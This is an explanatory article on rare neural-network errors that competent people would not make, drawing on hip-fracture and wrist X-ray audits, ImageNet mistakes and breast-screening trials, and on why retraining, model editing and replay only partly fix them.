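# Rare failures of neural networks that humans would not make, and the limits of retraining and editing as fixes

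## Average error, rare error and how a trained network is changed

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of learned numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Neural networks read X-rays, sort photographs, play Go, steer cars and answer questions in plain language. On some of these tasks, a network makes fewer mistakes on average than trained people do, but occasionally fails on a case that hardly any competent person would get wrong. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, a developer who hears of such a mistake can't fix it by correcting a line of code.

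### How training sets the weights

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, compare the weights to knobs that set how the machine turns inputs into outputs. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. For a photograph, the inputs are pixel values and the final outputs are a score for each category.

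Training uses a loss function to measure how wrong an output is. The loss is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. For each weight, the gradient of the loss shows how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a network has a single weight, w = 3, and outputs w × x for input x. On a training example with input 2 and correct answer 10, the network outputs 6, and the squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16. The derivative of that loss with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8, the output becomes 7.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. The same step changes the output for input 5 from 15 to 19, whether or not 15 was right, because both inputs are multiplied by the same weight.

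Real training repeats this on small batches of examples, and what it lowers is an average over all n of them:

average loss = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) / n

Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n in the average, and training continues, as LeCun and colleagues describe it, until that average stops falling. Developers then try the network on a test set of examples not used in training. They usually report the average error, which is the share of the test set that the network gets wrong.

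### What the average leaves out

Suppose experts and two networks each read the same 10,000 medical scans (the numbers are invented). Every expert reads 8,000 of them correctly. The other 2,000 are difficult, and a typical expert misreads 500 of those.

| | Errors on 8,000 plain scans | Errors on 2,000 difficult scans | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical expert | 0 | 500 | 5% |
| Network A | 0 | 300 | 3% |
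| Network B | 20 | 280 | 3% |

Both networks have an average error of 3%, which is lower than the expert's. But network B misreads the plain scans of 20 patients, making errors that no expert would have made, and the average error doesn't reflect this difference. A change to the weights that corrected 21 difficult scans but introduced errors on 20 plain ones would even count as an improvement, because it would lower the average error.

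Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured such gaps in real networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard network trained on the average loss got 97.3% of the test pictures right, but only 60.0% of those in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. For telling blond from dark hair in celebrity portraits, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

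These networks classified the training pictures almost perfectly, including the few rare ones in the worst group, but still failed on new pictures of the same sort. The failures were therefore not simply the result of fitting the common pictures at the expense of the rare ones.

Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average. This alone helped with the birds but not the portraits. Adding a strong penalty on large weights raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% for the birds and 86.7% for the portraits, and lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point. Changing the training can therefore reduce a rare failure, provided that someone has already identified the failing group and labelled the training examples accordingly.

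In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Vance roughly estimates how rarely people fail at driving. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in ten billion ends in a death. Vance compares this with an accuracy of roughly 99.9% for the best networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. A test of that size cannot establish a much higher accuracy, because a network with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still make no errors on it about one time in twenty.

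Readers of the essay reasonably objected that a driver can correct most bad decisions with another, and that engineers have spent a century making roads and cars more forgiving of mistakes. The figure of one in ten billion therefore reflects roads, cars and chances to recover as well as drivers' decisions, so it is not comparable to a classifier's error rate. The underlying distinction still seems sound, because benchmarks mostly measure average performance, while a job like driving depends on how rarely the worst failures happen.

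### Errors no person would make

"An error no person would make" is a slight exaggeration for a mistake on a case that competent people almost always get right. To call a mistake that, someone must have tested people. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (2026) shows why this matters by repeating a test of short puzzle statements on which people had earlier done fairly well. People did well again, but only when they could look back and forth between the statements and the question. When the layout discouraged rereading, they scored below a range of language models, and two of the newer models made no mistakes.

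Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that people tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge and often admit that they don't know. They argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and with full confidence.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) supports part of this. The researchers tested 32 language models from 2020 to 2023 on sums, anagrams and other tasks, and graded each question by the share of people they would expect to fail it. The models did worse on questions that people find hard, so the errors were not random. But they also failed on very easy questions, and making them larger did not produce a range of easy questions that they always got right. The one exception was a range of easy science questions on which GPT-4 was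 almost perfect. Those models are now old, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) still describes performance as "jagged", with gold-medal results in mathematics alongside failures on some seemingly simple tasks.

The term "edge case" covers several kinds of case that need different remedies. Naturally rare cases, like the waterbird on land, occur without anyone constructing them, but not often. They may be easy for a person to recognize, and a developer can collect more examples like them.

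Some failures happen because an adversary searched for an input that would cause them. Schneier and Sanders mention language models that answered dangerous questions when the questions were written as pictures made of typed characters, a trick no human would fall for. How often such inputs occur depends on how many people want to cause a failure, so the error rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to their frequency. The adversary can also search again after each correction.

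A case is merely hard if experts also get it wrong or disagree about it, as with an ambiguous handwritten digit in MNIST. A person could make the same mistake as the network on such a case, however rare it is, and there may be no agreed answer to train the network towards.

### Measuring whether machines and people fail on the same cases

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a statistic from the social sciences, Cohen's kappa, to compare errors case by case. Two raters agree on a case when both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, chance alone makes them agree at this rate:

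expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same cases.

If the typical expert and network B from the table, with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.97, are both wrong on the same 100 of 10,000 scans, then the expert alone is wrong on 400, the network alone on 200, and both are right on 9,300. Observed agreement is (9,300 + 100) / 10,000 = 0.940. Expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.923. Kappa is 0.017 / 0.077, or about 0.22. Nearly all of the observed agreement comes from both being right most of the time.

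Kappa also can't show whether a network makes mistakes on plain scans. Network A makes none, but it would get the same score if it too shared 100 errors with the expert. To find such mistakes, somebody has to know how people did on each case.

In the experiments, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, kappa was 0.33 between people, 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network of quite different design. The networks shared their mistakes with one another far more than with people, which suggests that a second network may miss many of the first one's errors. The pictures were artificial, and the networks date from 2019 or earlier. On silhouettes, the more accurate networks did fail more like people.

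### Why a network's error is unlike a bug

Suppose a calendar program gives February 1900 a twenty-ninth day. A programmer can find the leap-year rule, see that it lacks the exception for most century years, add the exception and work out which dates the change affects. Fixing ordinary software sometimes breaks other things too, but the programmer can trace how that happened.

Karpathy's *Software 2.0* (2017) was an early statement of the contrast between conventional software and neural networks. A person writes each instruction in conventional software, whereas people choose a network's training examples and rough architecture, and an optimisation procedure finds its weights. Karpathy remarks that writing weights directly "is kind of hard (I tried)". When a network fails on hard or rare cases, its developers add labelled examples of those cases and train it again. Karpathy is enthusiastic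 about this way of working but gives no data on how well such corrections hold.

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) point out in *Editable Neural Networks* that in most networks the output for any one input depends on all the weights, so an update meant to fix one mistake can worsen the results on other inputs. They describe two common workarounds. One is retraining (changing the weights by further training), in this case from scratch on the original data plus examples of the mistake. Fine-tuning is a form of retraining that takes less computation, because it starts from the existing weights and uses a smaller, chosen set of examples. The other is a lookup table of known bad inputs that overrides the network, but it fails when the same object appears from a different angle. They propose a form of model editing, which aims to change a trained model's behaviour on a stated target and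 leave the rest as it was.

### Three tests of a correction

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, use the example of a language model trained in 2019 that names Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson has taken over. A correction has *reliability* if the model now answers "Boris Johnson" to the question that the developer set out to correct. It has *generality* if the model also gives that answer to equivalent questions, such as "Who is the UK PM?". It has *locality* if answers to unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for, stay the same. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, define the tests formally. Write f for the old model, f′ for the corrected one, x for the corrected input and y for the desired output:

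- reliability: f′(x) = y
- generality: f′(x′) = y for every x′ equivalent to x
- locality: f′(z) = f(z) for every z unrelated to x

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) restates the same three, and *ROSE* (2026) still uses them for models that take both images and text.

A correction can pass two of the tests and fail the third. A lookup table is reliable and local but hardly generalizes. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned selected weights of GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, to change single facts from one dataset. The edited model gave the new answer to 99.9% of the target questions and 97.5% of the rephrasings, but only 1% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

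The locality test also has weaknesses. It compares the new output with the old one rather than with the correct one, so an old mistake that survives counts as a success. Researchers estimate locality on a sample of unrelated inputs, so it is also an average. If a correction introduced new errors on 20 plain cases in a sample of 10,000, it would still score 99.8%.

### The premises

The claim that retraining is a poor fix for errors no person would make depends on four premises, any of which could be false.

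1. Some networks with a lower average error than experts do make such errors. A hip-fracture detector that beat radiologists and missed an obvious fracture would be an instance.
2. Developers usually cannot correct one such error at a single place in the weights. An editing method that passed all three tests would count against this.
3. Retraining on the failing cases tends to fail at least one test: the error persists, or comes back in a variant, or new errors appear elsewhere.
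4. Some other remedy does better. Without this premise, retraining could be unreliable and still be the best fix on offer.

The bird photograph results are evidence against a strong reading of the third premise, because changing the training objective raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 84.6% and lowered average accuracy by less than one point. They don't show what happens when nobody knows in advance which group will fail.

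## A hip-fracture detector that beat radiologists and missed an obvious fracture

A hip-fracture detector built in Adelaide, Australia, provides documented evidence for the first of these premises. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) compared it with radiologists, tested it on X-rays from a second hospital and examined each of its mistakes. The network did better than every doctor they tested, but it missed a badly displaced fracture, in which the broken pieces have moved well out of line.

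### The reader study

The X-rays came from routine care at the Royal Adelaide Hospital between 2005 and 2015. The researchers trained the network on 45,786 images of single hips, 4,861 of which showed a fracture at the top of the thigh bone. They excluded hips with metal implants. For the test, they randomly selected 200 fractured and 200 unbroken hips from emergency patients whose X-rays were not used in training. The correct answers came from X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records.

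Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the same 400 images on diagnostic-quality monitors. They chose among four answers ranging from "definitely fracture" to "no fracture". In the main analysis, the researchers counted only "definitely fracture" as a positive reading because they wanted to know how often the network could spare a patient further scans.

The network gives each hip a score between 0 and 1 and reports a fracture when the score is above a chosen cut-off, called the operating point. The cut-off determines the network's sensitivity (the share of fractures it reports) and its specificity (the share of unbroken hips it clears). A lower cut-off catches more fractures but raises more false alarms. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.62, using development images to match the best radiologist's sensitivity. With that setting, the network missed 9 of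 the 200 test fractures and raised one false alarm. Its sensitivity was 95.5%, against 94.5% for the best radiologist, a difference of two fractures. Its specificity was 99.5%, and no doctor's exceeded 97.5%.

### AUC, and what happened at Stanford

The headline comparison used the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The same number has a simpler meaning:

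AUC = share of all pairs of one fracture and one unbroken hip in which the fracture has the higher score

The 400 test images make 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of one fractured and one unfractured hip. The network's AUC of 0.994 means that it put about 240 of them in the wrong order. Radiologists give answers instead of scores, so the researchers fitted a summary curve to the five readers' results, which gave an AUC of 0.969. When they also counted "likely fracture" readings as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a confidence interval that included the network's AUC, so the network's advantage is less certain by that measure.

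Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can't show whether a cut-off still works. Suppose three fractures score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and three unbroken hips score 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. The fracture scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a fracture and an unbroken hip, so the AUC is 0.89, and a cut-off of 0.5 catches two fractures. If every score were ten times smaller on another hospital's films, the AUC would still be 0.89, but the same cut-off would catch none of the fractures.

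Something similar happened when the researchers ran the network, unchanged, on 40 fractures and 41 unbroken hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California.

| Test images | AUC | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide | 0.994 | 0.62 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Stanford | 0.980 | 0.62 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Stanford | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

At the original setting, the network missed a quarter of the Stanford fractures, which the researchers say would make it clinically unusable there. Moving the cut-off to 0.0001 restored most of the lost performance without changing any weights. But they chose that value after seeing the results on the same 81 images, so the improved figures are probably too optimistic. In a thesis containing an earlier version of the study, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner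 (2021) admits that the team had no reasonable explanation for the shift. The arithmetic shows how the shift could leave the AUC nearly intact, but not why the Stanford films scored lower.

### The audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure the team followed, using the hip detector as an example. The auditors first write down what the system is for and what good it should do. They then map the system and the clinic around it, list the ways it could fail, and rank those by severity and likely frequency. After collecting the test data, the network's outputs and the records of earlier tests, they look for errors. Finally, they decide what to do about the risks.

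In the hip audit, a radiologist sorted the test fractures by location and displacement. The team compared the network with the five radiologist readers on each type and found nothing alarming. On the 74 severely displaced fractures, the network's AUC was 1.000 and the readers' was 0.946.

The radiologist then looked at each of the network's ten errors. Three were on hips with abnormal bone, either Paget's disease (a disorder of bone renewal) or a badly misshapen femoral head (the ball of the hip joint). A search of all 400 images found only six such hips, so the network was wrong on half of them, compared with 2.5% overall. Six hips are too few to establish an error rate. The researchers accept this and say an audit is meant to find possible dangers that deserve a proper test.

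The missed badly displaced fracture was a separate surprise, and it did not show up in the AUC by type of fracture. The network's AUC was 1.000 for badly displaced fractures, as it was for moderately displaced ones. Pairing 74 fractures with 200 unbroken hips gives 14,800 pairs, and an AUC that rounds to 1.000 allows at most 7 of them to be in the wrong order. So the missed fracture presumably scored higher than nearly every unbroken hip and still fell below 0.62.

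The team also made saliency maps, which are heat maps meant to show which parts of an image most influenced the output. These often highlighted the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, which forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists look for in an intact hip. In the missed case, the outer edge of the bone was clearly broken, but the displaced pieces formed a plausible curve on the inside. The network may have treated this false line as a sign of an intact hip. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution that saliency maps have known failings and that little can be concluded from one error.

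They call the miss "inhuman", but that is an expert's judgement of the film, and the article's main text doesn't give the five readers' answers on it. The readers' AUC was lower on severely displaced fractures than on any other type, which seems inconsistent with the idea that nobody misses them. However, a curve fitted through five readers gives only a rough estimate for a group of 74, and a reader who answered "likely fracture" would have counted as missing it. There is a good case that no person would make this error, but it rests more on opinion than on measurement.

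Liu and colleagues list remedies for developers, including retraining on more cases like the failures, moving the cut-off and narrowing the system's intended use. Clinics can't change the weights, but they can add human checks, exclude certain patients or withdraw the system. For misshapen hips, the auditors recommended monitoring and, if the problem proved real, exclusion. Exclusion works only if staff can recognise such hips before the network reads the films. It would not prevent another miss like the displaced fracture, because nobody knows which future films would mislead the network in the same way.

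### Why the network may have failed

Rarity is a plausible cause of the errors on abnormal bone, since the training films probably contained few such fractures, but it doesn't explain why the network missed the displaced fracture. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues had already broken down the Adelaide network's results on 643 fractures in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Severe displacement was the most common grade, with 228 cases, and the network caught 99.6% of them, missing about one. It did worst on subtle fractures, catching 90.0%, and on fractures through the neck of the bone, catching 91.1%.

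The 2019 paper is mainly about hidden stratification, in which one label covers several kinds of case that look different and the average hides poor results on one of them. Its most striking example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax X-rays in the test set showed one. A network with a widely copied design had an AUC of 0.87 on pneumothorax overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. The patients in danger are those without a drain, because nobody has treated them yet.

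The drain is also a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what doctors look for. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found an extreme case in a different hip-fracture network, trained on films from a New York hospital system. The network's AUC was 0.78 on an ordinary test set. The same image features also predicted the scanner model almost perfectly, and often predicted whether a doctor had marked the X-ray order as a priority.

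The researchers tested how much the network relied on such clues by matching each fracture with an unbroken hip from a similar patient, X-rayed in similar circumstances. Matching by age and sex alone barely changed the AUC, which was 0.76, so a check limited to demographics would have missed the problem. When they also matched symptoms and hospital variables such as the scanner, the AUC fell to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

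Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on the Adelaide network, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match, but the result is still fairly strong evidence that neither the scanner nor the patient's circumstances caused the network to miss the fracture. They suggest that the network may have been less exposed to such clues because it was given a high-resolution crop of the hip joint instead of a shrunken image of the whole film. The false Shenton's line is the only specific explanation offered for the missed displaced fracture, and nobody has tested it.

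### Wrist fractures and the value of different mistakes

*Musculoskeletal radiologist-level performance by using deep learning for detection of scaphoid fractures* (Hendrix, Hendrix and colleagues, 2022), a Dutch study, compared an algorithm's mistakes with people's answers case by case. It tested the algorithm and five experienced specialists on X-rays of 219 hands, 65 of which had a fracture of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. The algorithm's AUC was 0.88 and the specialists' average was 0.87.

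The algorithm made 29 mistakes, including 6 that none of the specialists made. Three of those six were missed fractures, two of which were evident to a person despite their blurred edges. Most of the specialists were wrong on 23 hands, and the algorithm was right on 12 of those. Many of the specialists' errors there were false alarms on worn or slightly misshapen joints. The two counts aren't symmetrical, because the 23 exclude mistakes made by only one or two specialists, but they show that the algorithm and the specialists could each catch some of the other's errors.

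Overall agreement would not have revealed this, because the algorithm agreed with each of the five specialists about as well as they agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, here applied to the diagnoses themselves, was between 0.56 and 0.65 for the algorithm and each specialist, and between 0.50 and 0.71 for pairs of specialists.

The counts also limit what pairing the algorithm with specialists could achieve. The algorithm and the majority of specialists were both wrong on 23 − 12 = 11 hands, so 11 errors would remain even if someone always picked the right side when they disagreed. In practice, the person choosing doesn't know which side is right. A clinic that acts on a fracture reported by either side will miss fewer fractures but get both sides' false alarms, while one that requires agreement will get fewer false alarms but miss more fractures.

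Four months later, Hendrix and colleagues had the same specialists read the cases again with the algorithm's output in front of them. Four of the five worked faster and three raised fewer false alarms, but none found more fractures, even though their errors and the algorithm's were complementary. One found 42 of the 65 fractures, down from 54 without the algorithm. This specialist's changes from right to wrong answers correlated only weakly with the algorithm's output, so simple deference to it may not explain the drop.

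### Screening clinics in 2025 and 2026

These fracture studies are too old to show how accurate medical AI is now, but researchers still consider hidden subgroups a current problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes imaging systems that do well on average but fail on groups that the available patient records may not identify. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that subtle differences in how a hospital takes its images can lower accuracy without triggering the usual detectors of unusual inputs.

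The best clinical evidence comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, AI software scored each mammogram and sent it to one radiologist if the risk looked low or intermediate, or to two if it looked high. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, and radiologists had 44% less reading work in the AI group.

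The final results concern interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, those rates amount to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. The trial established that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure, but did not establish that it was better.

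This is good evidence that the software and radiologists work well together, but weak evidence about blunders by the software alone. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram and could catch an obvious cancer that the software had scored low. The interval cancer rate is also an average, and many of the cancers it counts were invisible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms from 119 interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37.

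*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives more direct evidence of the software's own misses by comparing two versions of a marketed product. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, while the share of interval cancers given that score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update was a clear improvement on average, but about one in fifteen screen-detected cancers still fell outside the top score. Under a rule like MASAI's, one radiologist would read those mammograms instead of two. The percentages don't show how many of those cancers were obvious.

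Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used the software as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any examination above a set score went to a consensus meeting even if neither had flagged it. The software could therefore flag more examinations but could not overrule a radiologist's suspicion, so a miss no human would make did no harm as long as a radiologist saw the cancer. But two people must still read every mammogram, so this design does not save labour as MASAI did.

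AI can also add to existing checks without replacing any, by directing extra tests to patients whom radiologists have cleared. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial among women with negative mammograms whom AI had rated as high-risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure".

All these arrangements limit the effect of the software's errors without correcting its weights. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports on a much larger test, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. A trial of that size could measure how often AI misses cancers that people find obvious, if radiologists review the cancers it scored low and record which ones were obvious.

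## What retraining an image classifier repairs and what it breaks

The breast-screening trials worked around a network's errors, but developers can also retrain a network on the cases it gets wrong. Image classifiers, which sort photographs into fixed categories, are good for studying the effects of retraining because researchers can run the old and new versions on the same thousands of labelled pictures. But retraining can only fix real mistakes, and it is reasonable to suspect that most of the errors left in very accurate classifiers are bad labels.

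### The mistakes left on ImageNet

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked this in *When does dough become a bagel?* using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They examined all 676 pictures that a network with three billion weights appeared to get wrong in a test set for which earlier researchers had listed the acceptable labels. Five of the team reviewed the pictures as a panel, which was sometimes laborious. To decide whether a yellow car was a taxi, they identified a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of that city's taxis and found the same model and number-plate design.

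The panel dismissed 298 of the 676 mistakes because the network's answer was acceptable or debatable, or because the label was faulty. So the suspicion about bad labels was partly right. Most of the other 378 mistakes confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. But the panel rated 155 of the 378 as "major", meaning that a person who understands the categories would find the answer obviously wrong. In one, the network classified a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

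On 1,000 pictures that people had also labelled, the network scored 97.8% and the best person 97.4%, although that person did better than the network on inanimate objects. This supports the first premise, but with the same weakness as the hip-fracture audit. The panel judged which mistakes were obvious and did not test the 155 pictures on other people.

Vasudevan and colleagues also collected 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong networks made a major mistake. A network outside that group, with one of the highest overall scores on ImageNet, got 42 right, while most older networks got between 10 and 25. Better training therefore fixes some of these mistakes, although networks that were not used to choose the pictures have an advantage over those that were.

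Adding training pictures to a few categories would not remove many of the 378 mistakes, because most pairs of confused categories occurred only once or twice. Some individual mistakes did have a plausible cause. For example, the network mistook a picture of a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel, and the ten training pictures it represented most similarly to this one all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. An obvious remedy would be to train it on more pictures of hammers outdoors.

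### How one gradient step spreads

Write f(x) for the network's "hammer" score on picture x, and x* for the picture it gets wrong. A gradient step on x* changes the weights by

change in weights = −η × L′ × ∇f(x*)

Here η is the step size and L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score at x*. The gradient ∇f(x*) is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how strongly the score at x* responds to that weight. For a small change in the weights, the score at any other picture x changes by roughly ∇f(x) · (change in weights), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Putting the two together gives

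change in f(x) ≈ −η × (∇f(x) · ∇f(x*)) × L′

Suppose a network has three weights and outputs "hammer" whenever the score is above zero. The failing picture scores −0.5 and should score 1. With squared error as the loss, L′ = 2 × (−0.5 − 1) = −3. If η is 0.1, one training step on the failing picture changes every picture's score by 0.3 times its dot product with the failing picture.

| Picture | Gradient | Dot product with ∇f(x*) | Score before | Change | Score after |
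|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing hammer, outdoors | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 1.0 |
| Another hammer, outdoors | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | −0.4 | +1.2 | 0.8 |
| Teapot | (0, 1, 3) | 1 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.1 |

The step corrects the labels of both hammers but also makes the classifier label the teapot a hammer. By the three tests, the correction is reliable and general but not local, and the same dot product produces both the generality and the damage. The teapot's score would have stayed the same only if its dot product had been zero. Training does nothing to make the dot product zero for unrelated pictures, since they share the same weights.

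Researchers call this dot product the empirical neural tangent kernel. It becomes a matrix for a network with many outputs, such as a language model that scores every possible next word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this matrix to study fine-tuning and notes that computing it directly is infeasible for a model with seven billion weights. A developer therefore can't directly compute everything that a training step will disturb.

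The formula is an approximation, and the gradients can change during training, but it is often a good one. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested it on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved as the kernel predicts when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word.

The influence is also equal in both directions, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves for one training step. In the example, the developer could now train on the teapot, with a target of −1 and half the step size. Its score would fall from 0.1 to −1.0. The same step would lower the first hammer's score by 0.11, to 0.89, and the second's by 0.33, to 0.47, so all three answers would be right. Retraining can therefore still work even though each gradient step affects other images, but the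 developer could repair the teapot error only after noticing it.

### How little one rare case weighs

Suppose a network trains on a million examples. On one of them, it gives the right answer a probability below 1%, for a loss of 5, and its average loss on the others is 0.01. Fixing the bad case completely would lower the overall average from 0.010005 to 0.01. If the same update also raised the loss on every other example by just 0.00001, the overall average would rise instead.

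The developer could count the case 10,000 times. It would then contribute 10,000 × 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.05 to the training loss, five times as much as all the other examples combined. An update that removed this contribution would lower the training loss even if the average loss on the other examples rose almost sixfold, to just under 0.06.

A large network may avoid this trade-off, because it often has enough parameters to fit both the rare case and the common ones. But it may just memorise the rare picture. The networks in the waterbird experiments classified their rare training pictures almost perfectly but still failed on new ones. Giving the rare case extra weight in training makes the network more likely to get that case right, but doesn't ensure that it will get equivalent cases right.

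### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

Fine-tuning only on the failing cases removes the old examples from the average loss. The loss then no longer rises when the network gets worse at those examples, so training does not correct the new errors. Researchers call the resulting decline in earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, or rehearsal, in which developers mix old examples with the new ones. The extra step on the teapot was a small example of replay.

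Replay protects old behaviour only as far as the replayed examples represent it. If a developer keeps a random 1% of a million old examples, a case that occurs only once in the million has a 1% chance of being kept. Some developers no longer have the old data. In a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues, a language model generated its own examples to replay, which reduced the forgetting caused by a sequence of fine-tuning runs.

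*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reviews that experiment among earlier studies, many of which had reported severe forgetting. Harmon and colleagues instead examined nearly 30 combinations of models and the kinds of further training that developers use in practice. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. Without the subtraction, a model that guessed at random between two answers both before and after training would appear to have forgotten 25% of the questions (0.5 × 0.5).

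Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. Training a basic model to reason step by step greatly improved its mathematics and logic and caused little forgetting, except on questions about culture and general knowledge. This is good evidence that further training does not generally ruin a model's earlier abilities.

A wrong answer after training doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. A model specialised in programming might answer a question about the US president and then continue with computer code, making the answer hard to extract. Showing the model a few sample questions and answers first reduced the problem.

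### Negative flips

Retraining can change which pictures a network gets wrong even when its overall accuracy stays the same. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two copies of a standard image network, ResNet-152, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the ImageNet test pictures correctly, but on 10.4% of the pictures one was right and the other wrong. Replacing the first copy with the second would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the pictures and correct errors on as many others.

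A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the updated version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip negatively, so

change in average error = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 cut the average error from 30.24% to 25.85%. The negative flip rate (the share of pictures that only the old network classified correctly) was 4.89%, so the positive flip rate (the share that only the new network classified correctly) must have been 9.28%. The new network corrected nearly twice as many errors as it introduced, but it still introduced about 2,400 on a test set of 50,000 pictures.

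They then tried several remedies, starting with the simplest case, in which ResNet-18 replaces another ResNet-18 trained on the same data.

| Method | Average error of the new version | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Double weight on pictures the old version got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

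Focal distillation adds a penalty to the loss whenever the new network's scores differ from the old network's. The penalty is six times as strong on training pictures that the old network classified correctly, because those are the answers worth copying. Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips and raised the average error by about 0.2 points. When the researchers made the penalty 21 times as strong on those pictures, the average error rose to 33.55% and the flip rate to 6.94%.

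The ensembles averaged the scores of 16 separately trained networks for both the old and new versions. They gave the fewest flips but needed about 16 times as many weights, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large systems.

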